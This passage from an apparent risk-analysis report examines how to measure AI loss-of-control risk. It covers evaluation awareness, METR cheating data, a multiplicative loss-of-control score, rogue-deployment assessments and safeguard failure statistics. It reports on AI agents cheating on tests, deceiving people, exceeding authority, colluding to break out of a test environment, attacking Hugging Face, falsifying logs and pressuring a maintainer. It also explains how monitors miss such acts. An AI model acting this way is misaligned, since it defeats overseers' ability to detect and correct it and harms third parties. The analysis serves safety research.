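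Using automation as the model's clock also assumes something about policy, namely that developers fix problems faster when automation grows faster. The speed of progress doesn't affect the results only because of this assumption. EleutherAI calculates the fix rate ρ by dividing the time automation takes to double, about five months, by the time known misbehaviour takes to halve, about four. If automation doubled only every 30 months and developers kept fixing problems at the same calendar speed, ρ would be six times as high, enough to bring the central path down to 10%.

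Several other inputs rest on little evidence. The estimate that monitors see half of all misbehaviour is based on experiments in which monitors caught between 30% and 90% of hidden side tasks, and on companies' records of detecting intruders in their own networks. EleutherAI has no strong reason for setting the evasion advantage at 2 and says it could not rule out a value of 10. It lists observability, evasion, self-propagation and leakage from AI among the inputs that better evidence could easily overturn.

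### Predictions and warning signs

EleutherAI finds support for one prediction, that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same old model. Anthropic has repeatedly tested older models with newer versions of Petri, an automated toolkit for auditing behaviour, and publishes the scores. A given model's scores tend to get worse with each new version of Petri. The model cannot have changed, so the newer audits may be finding misbehaviour that the earlier ones missed.

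This is modest support, partly because Anthropic also changed the AI models that judge the results. A stricter judge, or one that raises more false alarms, would have the same effect. The scores run from 1 to 10 and are not rates of misbehaviour. The same prediction follows from almost any account in which auditors improve with practice, so the result does little to confirm the equations for leakage and self-propagation.

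Repeating such audits could still improve the calibration. If newer tools eventually stopped finding more misbehaviour in an old model, its measured rate would probably be close to its true rate. Comparing that rate with the first audit's result would show how much misbehaviour the first audit missed. EleutherAI therefore recommends that companies preserve old models along with the tools and settings in which they worked. But the estimates would always arrive late and would describe a less capable system than the one in use.

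The most distinctive prediction remains untested. If policy doesn't change, observed misbehaviour should start to curve upwards as AI takes over more of the development work, because self-propagation then adds to leakage. EleutherAI expects researchers to find misbehaviour spreading between models or sessions alongside this rise. A rise without such spread would suggest a different cause.

Observed misbehaviour is an imperfect warning because the observed rate depends on both the true rate and the share that monitors detect (O_obs × u). An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that the true rate is 5% and monitors detect half of it, or that the true rate is about 8% and they detect 30%. On the central path, the true rate rises from 5% to 25%, while the observed rate rises only from 2.5% to about 8%.

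The signal persists for two reasons. Evasion already grows with the complexity of AI systems, so deliberate evasion adds little at first. Uncooperative labour also needs time to develop better ways to hide, and monitors can catch some of it in the meantime. A sudden jump in leakage therefore produces a visible rise in observed misbehaviour before evasion improves enough to hide it. But if leakage rises slowly when observability is already low, it may leave no obvious trace.

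EleutherAI tested a simple rule that sorts 900 sampled runs by whether observed misbehaviour is above today's level when AI labour matches human labour. Overall, 35% of runs end with a low uncooperative share, compared with 60% of those at or below today's level and 29% of those above it. The rule separates the runs better when it is applied once AI labour is five times human labour, where the corresponding percentages are 79% and 22%.

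These percentages imply that when AI labour equals human labour, only about a fifth of all runs are at or below today's level. The alarm would therefore go off in about two-thirds of the runs that end well and fail to go off in about one in eight of those that end badly. Waiting until AI labour is five times human labour reduces the false alarms to about half of the good runs, but some of the bad runs have crossed the line by then.

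A good record is never conclusive, however long it is. For every sampled run that ends well, EleutherAI found another that ends badly, with observed rates that always stay within two percentage points of each other. High rates are more informative, because if monitors correctly find misbehaviour in 20% of tasks, the true share must be above 10%.

### Why slower growth may not let oversight catch up

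*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the mathematics of economic growth to the race. It models a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that improves AI, with improvements arriving at random times. If the feedback is strong enough, capability in the model becomes infinite at some date, and the equations stop being usable at that point. With the paper's illustrative values and improvements that each double capability, that date is 19 months away on average, with a 90% range from about 10 to 32 months. This range reflects only the random timing of improvements (aleatory uncertainty), because the calculation treats all the rates as known.

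Their comparison of capability with oversight is a separate extension without randomness. Suppose a fixed share θ of automated research goes to oversight. Capability A and oversight S then grow at rates proportional to

A^(1 − β) × ((1 − θ)A)^λ for capability

S^(1 − β_S) × (θA)^(λ_S) for oversight

The exponents λ and λ_S describe how much extra research labour achieves in each field, and β and β_S describe how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the case where capability would explode, the ratio S/A falls to zero if λ_S − β_S is smaller than λ − β, and grows without limit if λ_S − β_S is larger. The share θ changes the timing and the levels along the way, but affects the limit of S/A only if the two differences are equal.

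Slowing capability growth doesn't necessarily change this. In one example, AI developers gradually move more research from capabilities to oversight, just enough to turn the explosion in capability into exponential growth. By the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, 99% of automated research goes to oversight. If oversight started at the same level as capability, it has grown only 140-fold, because new ideas for oversight quickly become harder to find.

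This conflicts with EleutherAI's finding that tripling the monitoring effort could permanently contain uncooperative labour. In EleutherAI's equations, a given amount of cooperative labour always produces the same amount of monitoring, and each unit of new automation adds the same amount of passive difficulty. Li and colleagues allow oversight research to become harder over time, so a fixed increase in effort can lose its effect. Deciding which assumption is closer to the truth requires data on the productivity of safety research, and Li and colleagues recommend measuring its exponents as well as its budget.

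Li and colleagues warn against using S/A to judge whether oversight is adequate, since nobody has shown what ratio would be enough. A policy can also gain valuable time over a few years without changing the eventual ratio. They list as an open problem how much research to move to oversight when the strength of the feedback is itself uncertain.

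## Measuring capability and propensity in present models

Every risk model so far needs figures for what existing AI systems can do or how often they misbehave. Gomez took her capability ranges from a developer's tests, and EleutherAI's central path starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%. Such a figure is only evidence about an input, so a modeller has to judge how the test conditions differed from the situation in the risk model and correct for the difference before using it. The correction can be larger than the figure itself.

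### Elicitation, test recognition and saturation

A test understates a model's capability if the testers don't get its best performance, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, shows how large the effect can be. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness (the software around a model that manages its tools and memory) and 99.9% with a provider-specific one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard harness lets the model keep notes, while the provider-specific one also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. To argue that a system can't do something dangerous, a developer needs its best possible score with any tools it might have in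 deployment. A failed test doesn't provide that, because the system might have succeeded with a better harness.

Which model ranks higher can also depend on the test. On Epoch AI's general capability index, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, but on software engineering it trails by 164 to 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The software engineering comparison is more relevant to the risk of losing control through sabotaged code.

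Scores can also overstate what a model can do in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real research work. METR has tried to address this with longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

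Test recognition mainly distorts measurements of propensity. If a model recognizes a share q of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, then

measured rate = (1 − q) × true rate

If a model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. A model that never recognizes a test and misbehaves 1% of the time gets the same result. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, although both did about equally well on most alignment tests. He concludes that equal scores probably mean alignment has got worse, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. That inference is reasonable, but signs of awareness don't show how much awareness changes a model's behaviour.

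Tests stop distinguishing between models when scores are near the maximum. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A far more capable successor could not score higher on ExploitBench, so a risk model that used this score as its input would show no increase in hacking ability.

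### One model with three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced only an uncertain estimate of the model's capability. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

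METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None stated |

The first method assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which METR can't know. The third treats an answer obtained by cheating as proof that it could. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a model this capable, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

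The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America describes METR's original trend, that difference is about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

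The standard scoring rule counts breaking into the hidden parts of a test environment as a failure, even though that skill could help a system escape oversight. A model of loss of control would therefore do better with two separate inputs, one for the ability to do long tasks as instructed and one for the ability to get around restrictions. Such break-ins are also evidence about propensity.

### Why propensity has no single value

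METR believes that cheating rates depend partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the task. They also depend heavily on the task's difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once it was hard enough. Companies usually report much lower rates because cheating becomes this common only on very difficult or impossible tasks.

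A system's propensity to cheat across a whole deployment is therefore an average over the tasks it will meet. Suppose it cheats on 80% of very hard tasks and 0.5% of all others. If very hard tasks make up 1% of its work, it cheats on about 1.3% of tasks overall. If they make up 10%, the rate is about 8.5%, even though the model is the same. This average covers only cheating, and a system that fakes a test result may never try to escape human control.

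After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed a propensity test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. At 95% confidence, a model with no violations in 100 independent cases could still have a true violation rate as high as 3%, or about 0.3% with 1,000 cases. These limits apply outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there.

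Before Astra's release, METR wrote that it found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report this, it would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more if later models visibly misbehaved much less, since training could have taught them to evade detection. The drop from 48% to zero is consistent with both evasion and successful alignment. METR says that ruling out evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a test before release doesn't provide.

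### A score for loss of control

A team led by researchers at Tsinghua University has made the most systematic attempt to turn such measurements into one number. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* multiplies three factor scores:

LoC = M × C × E

where M stands for misaligned motive, C for harm-enabling capability and E for monitoring evasion. The researchers divided these three factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1:

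| Factor | Aspects | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | 10 | Dropping a settled answer when it would threaten the model's survival |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 8 | Fixing real faults in software |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 | Explaining away a logged action to a monitor |

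Each aspect's score is the average of its tasks, and each factor's score is the average of its aspects. Multiplying illustrative factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.096. The 13 models came from eight developers and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in three Alibaba models raised the motive score by 18% to 33%, so a measured propensity can depend on a setting that the user controls.

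To test whether the score is predictive, the team built 400 test cases in contained environments: 20 scenarios with 20 variations each. The scenarios cover four kinds of danger: a model altering its own capabilities, attacking competing agents, pursuing a hidden objective, and cooperating with other AI systems to evade restrictions. Every scenario combines one aspect from each factor. In one, an agent has to train a classifier on a shared computer that is almost out of memory. It can free memory by killing another program and describing this to the monitor as routine optimization. A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful action and the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, misses it.

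Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. The correlation across all pairs of a model and a scenario was 0.57, using only the aspects that each scenario involves. Within the four kinds of danger, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The score also predicted which of the 20 scenarios a given model would fail, with correlations of 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7.

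### What the correlations can support

The score is useful for ranking models, but it isn't a probability, even of failing the test cases. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of them, while no model scored above 0.17. A correlation can't reveal this mismatch because multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. A modeller could fit a line that converts scores into failure rates, but it would only give the probability of a simulated failure under one particular monitor.

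Thirteen models is also a small sample. If they were independent draws from a larger population, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. The paper gives no interval. Five of the 13 models come from Alibaba, so the effective sample is probably smaller. The lower figure of 0.57 is partly due to noise. With 20 cases per scenario, an estimate of a true 30% failure rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for an average over all 400 cases. Some of the unexplained variation between scenarios is therefore chance and isn't evidence against the score.

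Some of the agreement may come from the study's design. The researchers built both the component tests and the scenarios from the same 13 aspects, so a model that deceives a monitor in a short test is likely to deceive a similar monitor in a longer one. They call the score prospective, meaning that short tests predict the results of longer ones. But they tested the same models on both, and nobody has yet used the score to predict an incident in deployment.

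The scenarios also give the model part of its motive. In one, the agent's instructions are to copy malicious code to a hidden location before deleting the original. In another, the agent's assigned role presents alignment as something that reduces capability. A failure under such instructions shows that the model will go along with a harmful objective and can conceal it. It is weak evidence of how often the model would form that objective by itself, which is the propensity needed to estimate the probability of losing control.

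GPT-4.1 was both the monitor and the judge that decided afterwards whether the harmful action had taken place. As judge, it had the full log, a list of suspicious actions to look for, and access to the environment, so it probably caught more than it did as monitor. But an action it missed in both roles would count as safe. That error would favour the models that are best at hiding their actions, and a stronger monitor might change the ranking as well as the failure rates.

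Several component tests measure something other than what their labels suggest. In one curiosity task, a model's motive score rises the more often it asks for clarification of ambiguous requests, which is usually good behaviour. Within monitoring evasion, recognizing a monitor counts as much as sabotaging it, although the models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness and 0.21 for sabotage. Two models with the same E could therefore pose quite different dangers.

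The ranking is out of date because GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than the OpenAI model in the study. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and the correlation may not hold for models that recognize a larger share of the component tests.

### Multiplication, addition or a single factor

The researchers don't report whether the product predicts failures better than a sum or a single factor would. With data from thirteen models, the difference would probably be too small to detect. For example, if M varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, C between 0.5 and 0.7, and E between 0.3 and 0.5, all independently, the product M × C × E has a correlation of about 0.97 with the sum M + C + E.

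The two formulas give clearly different results only when one factor is close to zero, as in a capable and evasive model with almost no misaligned motive. Testing such models would show whether failures require all three factors.

The paper offers evidence against using capability alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 fails much less often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. Evasion alone might predict failures about as well as the product of all three factors, since it varies more between models than the other two.

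An experiment on Qwen3.5-27B comes closer to testing cause and effect. The team trained the model against the three motives on which it scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25% with little loss of general ability. This supports the claim that motive contributes to failures, but adding the factors instead of multiplying them would also predict a reduction. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at lowered the rate only from 32% to 30%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both measures together lowered it to 22%. The researchers acknowledge that multiplying the factors leaves out finer interactions between them and that their simulations need to be more realistic.

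### Means, motive and opportunity in words

METR used nearly the same three factors to assess AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but gave its judgement in words rather than numbers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment is much less severe than permanent loss of control, but could be a step towards it. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them.

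METR concluded in its *Progress Report March* (2026) that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It judged that they couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Poor judgement was the main limit on agents' means. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. In one test, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models had to tell 16 effective plans for getting around monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and scored close to chance. With 32 plans, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the result rules out expert judgement but not a modest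 ability. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it earned nothing in any of four runs.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on incidents, training incentives and companies' own adversarial tests. The Tsinghua score depends almost entirely on the kind of evidence METR discounted. Other researchers can repeat the Tsinghua tests and get a number. METR's judgement draws on evidence closer to real use, but it would have to be converted into a number before it could be used in a formula.

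Turning METR's "plausibly" into 20% or 60% would add information that METR didn't supply. The report is more useful for deciding which events to model. It separates starting a rogue deployment from making it robust, and it identifies a specific weakness in the agents' capabilities as the main obstacle. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the report's conclusion shouldn't be used in estimates for late 2026 without new tests.

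Readers also have to take some of the evidence on trust. Companies could leave the exercise silently before approving the use of their information, and they could redact non-public details. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. No company had the right to approve the final report. In METR's later assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). An outside modeller can use a conclusion based on redacted evidence but can't recalculate it.

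### Weak evidence and low risk

An October 2026 review examined how far the published experiments support concern about loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and concentrate on systems that seek power. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, on three kinds of validity:

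- Construct validity means that a test measures the property it claims to measure, for example deception and not a memorized pattern.
- Content validity means that it covers the whole property.
- External validity means that the result also holds in real deployment.

Three authors rated each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. A study rated insufficient on any of the three criteria counted as "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary ratings made the finding "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result, and mostly reasonable ratings would have made it "highly" plausible or implausible.

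The review's overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", and no study achieved high external validity. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of autonomous replication have conflicting results. The evidence on situational awareness leans towards models lacking it, but the verdict changes from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly the raters score. This seems to conflict with the high awareness scores in the Tsinghua study. However, the review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and it warns that such tests often can't separate awareness from memorized facts.

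"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence and has no probability attached. A low grade means the experiments should change a modeller's estimate only a little, in either direction. Suppose the modeller begins with a 10% probability that a system would evade oversight if it could, and a safe system passes a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If a dangerous system usually recognizes the test and passes 80% of the time, the test is weak evidence, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 8.6%.

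Uuk and colleagues add that the evidence may stay weak even if the danger grows. The most realistic test of autonomous replication would let a capable system try to spread across real networks, which no responsible researcher would do. High external validity may therefore be out of reach for the most dangerous properties, and regulators who demand the same standard of proof for every risk will tend to underrate this one. The review's sample, however, probably overstates the risk, since its authors chose studies partly for their influence and striking positive results attract more attention. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in better evaluation, and reject both dismissal and short-term alarm.

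Weak evidence leaves more of the estimate to the modeller's starting judgement and calls for a wider input distribution. Widening the distribution can raise the expected risk, even though weak evidence doesn't show that the risk is high. For example, if a propensity has a log-uniform distribution from 5% to 20%, its median is 10% and its mean is about 11%. If the evidence is so poor that the range must be 1% to 100%, the median is still 10%, but the mean is about 21%.

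## Measuring how often safeguards fail

Knowing how well a system's safeguards work matters more when a modeller cannot estimate its propensity precisely. The probabilities of failure on demand in the six-path model came mostly from judgement. Testers can instead estimate such a probability by making many attempts to get past a safeguard and counting how many succeed.

### Inference from trials

If *k* of *n* independent trials end in failure, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is *k*/*n*. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. One common version, the Wilson interval, has the limits

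(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96. Two failures in 50 trials give an estimate of 4% and an interval from 1.1% to 13.5%. Forty failures in 1,000 trials give the same estimate, but the interval shrinks to between 3.0% and 5.4%. The 95% is a property of the method: if testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Reliable safeguards often produce no failures at all in testing, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

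(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million, and two raise it to about 6.3 million.

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a probability distribution for the failure rate, so a bound alone is not enough. If a modeller starts with equal weight on every rate from 0 to 1 and then observes k failures in n trials, the result is a beta distribution with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 trials without a failure, that mean is about 1%. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives a mean of about 0.5%. The starting assumption can therefore change the simulation's input by a factor of two when no failures have been observed.

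The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, *n* trials with no observed failures bound the failure rate at about 6/*n*.

### Small rates over billions of tasks

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of tasks. If a service handles a billion tasks a day and its safeguards fail in one task in a million, it has about 1,000 failures a day. To have a 95% chance of no failures in a day, it would need a failure rate of about 5 in 100 billion.

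To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need about 58 billion trials without a failure. At any scale, the test has to be about 58 times as large as the use it is meant to cover. No developer can do this before releasing a widely used system, so some safeguards have to limit the damage after others have failed.

Most of those 1,000 daily failures would probably be minor, such as an agent reading a file it had no permission to open. A model of loss of control needs the rate of failures with consequences people can't reverse. That rate is much lower, and there is even less data on it.

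### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has reported one of the few real incidents with a known number of trials. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge in simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

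Ten in 122 is 8.2%. AISI traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rates by model follow from its figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
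| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. The intervals are also too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If this halved the effective number of runs, the overall interval would be 3.6% to 17.8%.

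None of these figures measures how often safeguards fail in deployment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI says the public can't access the models in this configuration and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

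An estimate for deployment requires the probability of an attempt in deployment and the probability that the safeguards then fail. The 122 runs measure attempts under conditions that differ from deployment, and they provide very little information about how likely the safeguards are to fail. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so its clean record doesn't help to estimate how likely it is to fail when an agent does try. The maintainer's refusal is one success in one trial, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

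Test conditions can greatly change the failure rate. OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during a hacking test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with its production software and standing instructions. Dividing AISI's 8.2% by 100 would give less than 0.1%, but the factor comes from preliminary experiments on a different test, and OpenAI doesn't claim that the reduction is always so large. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a much higher rate for Mythos 5, which took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of Anthropic's own simulation runs. Anthropic cautioned that its test does not predict real-world behaviour.

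### Failures shared by many agents

The Hugging Face breach shows how treating agents as independent trials can mislead a modeller. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a hacking test called ExploitGym to evaluate agents that should have had no contact with the internet or with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 took part in the attack.

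If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, under 4% of the agents took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined. If each of them had joined independently with a probability of 4%, about 20 would have joined.

Statisticians can express such dependence as an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents. With a correlation of 0.5, 700 agents provide about as much information as two independent ones. For estimating how often breaches happen, this one is closer to a single failure than to 700.

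Sharing also raises the failure rate, even when the safeguard and the agents' individual skills stay the same. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a safeguard. If they work alone, the expected number that get through is 1.2, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. If any agent that succeeds tells all the others, and they use the same route, the expected number rises to about 840.

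METR found that a group of agents achieved things that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others information. Testing one agent against one safeguard would not measure these effects of working as a group.

The agents also shared a motive. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Faulty tasks were a common cause of the agents' attempts to leave the test environment, so a tester who had removed every faulty task might have concluded that such attempts were rare.

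Counting what the agents did is also difficult. METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. Its automated search missed at least one case that METR knew of, so the true share is probably higher. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but anyone who estimates failure rates from logs has to allow for the possibility that the tested system changed them.

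Establishing that a trial was clean can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its investigation, or around $300 per transcript if all of the credits are counted as spending on transcript review. Reviewing three million transcripts at that price would cost more than $900 million. Routine tests are shorter and easier to check, but less likely to contain an attack of this kind.

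### Detection and containment times

METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the sequence of detection and response comes from OpenAI's own account:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They finished repairing it the next day.
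- On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different weakness in the same service.
- From 11 to 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation in which OpenAI recognized its agents' likely role. It began containment the next day.

A model that gives monitoring a single probability of working doesn't fit these events. The June alert worked, but the decision that followed it did not stop the agents. The later alert also worked, but it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Timing decides the outcome, as in the earlier case of a stop command that came too late, so a risk model needs to include how long detection takes, how long the response takes, and how long the system needs to do harm.

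A simple version assumes that monitoring is equally likely to notice the activity in every hour. If detection takes *d* hours on average, the response takes *r* hours, and the system needs *t* hours to cause harm, the probability that people are too late is

e^(−(t − r)/d)

provided that *t* is longer than *r*. With an average detection time of 24 hours and a response time of one hour, people are too late in about 5% of cases if the system needs 72 hours. If it needs 13 hours, they are too late in about 61%. The agents at Hugging Face were in fact that fast: OpenAI says that they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

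OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Neither target covers the time before a monitor detects the activity. At AISI, staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Faster detection could have made a much larger difference in that case than a faster response.

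OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a judgement made in hindsight about an attack OpenAI already understands. It is some evidence that the monitoring would detect the same attack if it happened again, but weaker evidence that it would detect an attack by agents that have learned to avoid it.

### Incident counts without a denominator

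Public trackers such as the Loss of Control Observatory collect reported incidents, and it is tempting to turn their totals into a rate. The total is really a product of four quantities:

reported incidents = tasks × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

If a tracker records 50 incidents one year and 200 the next, the failure rate may have quadrupled. It may also have stayed the same while use doubled and people became twice as likely to report incidents. It could even have halved, if use grew eightfold and reporting didn't change. Outsiders usually don't know the failure rate, the amount of use, or how likely people are to report incidents.

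The number of safeguard failures found depends on how hard people look for them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). AISI also began auditing past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. Because one discovery prompted the search for others, several disclosures in one summer are weaker evidence of a sudden deterioration than they seem.

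Anthropic's 141,000 provides a denominator, but probably the wrong one. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. Models in properly sealed environments could not reach anyone, so the denominator should count only runs with an open connection. Anthropic adds that it had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. A tracker would count an intrusion as one incident whether the model believed its target was simulated or knew it was real, although the first is weaker evidence of harmful propensity.

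The unit of counting is just as uncertain. A database could record AISI's case as 19 actions, 10 runs, or one incident, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Anyone comparing two trackers first has to find out which of these each one counts.

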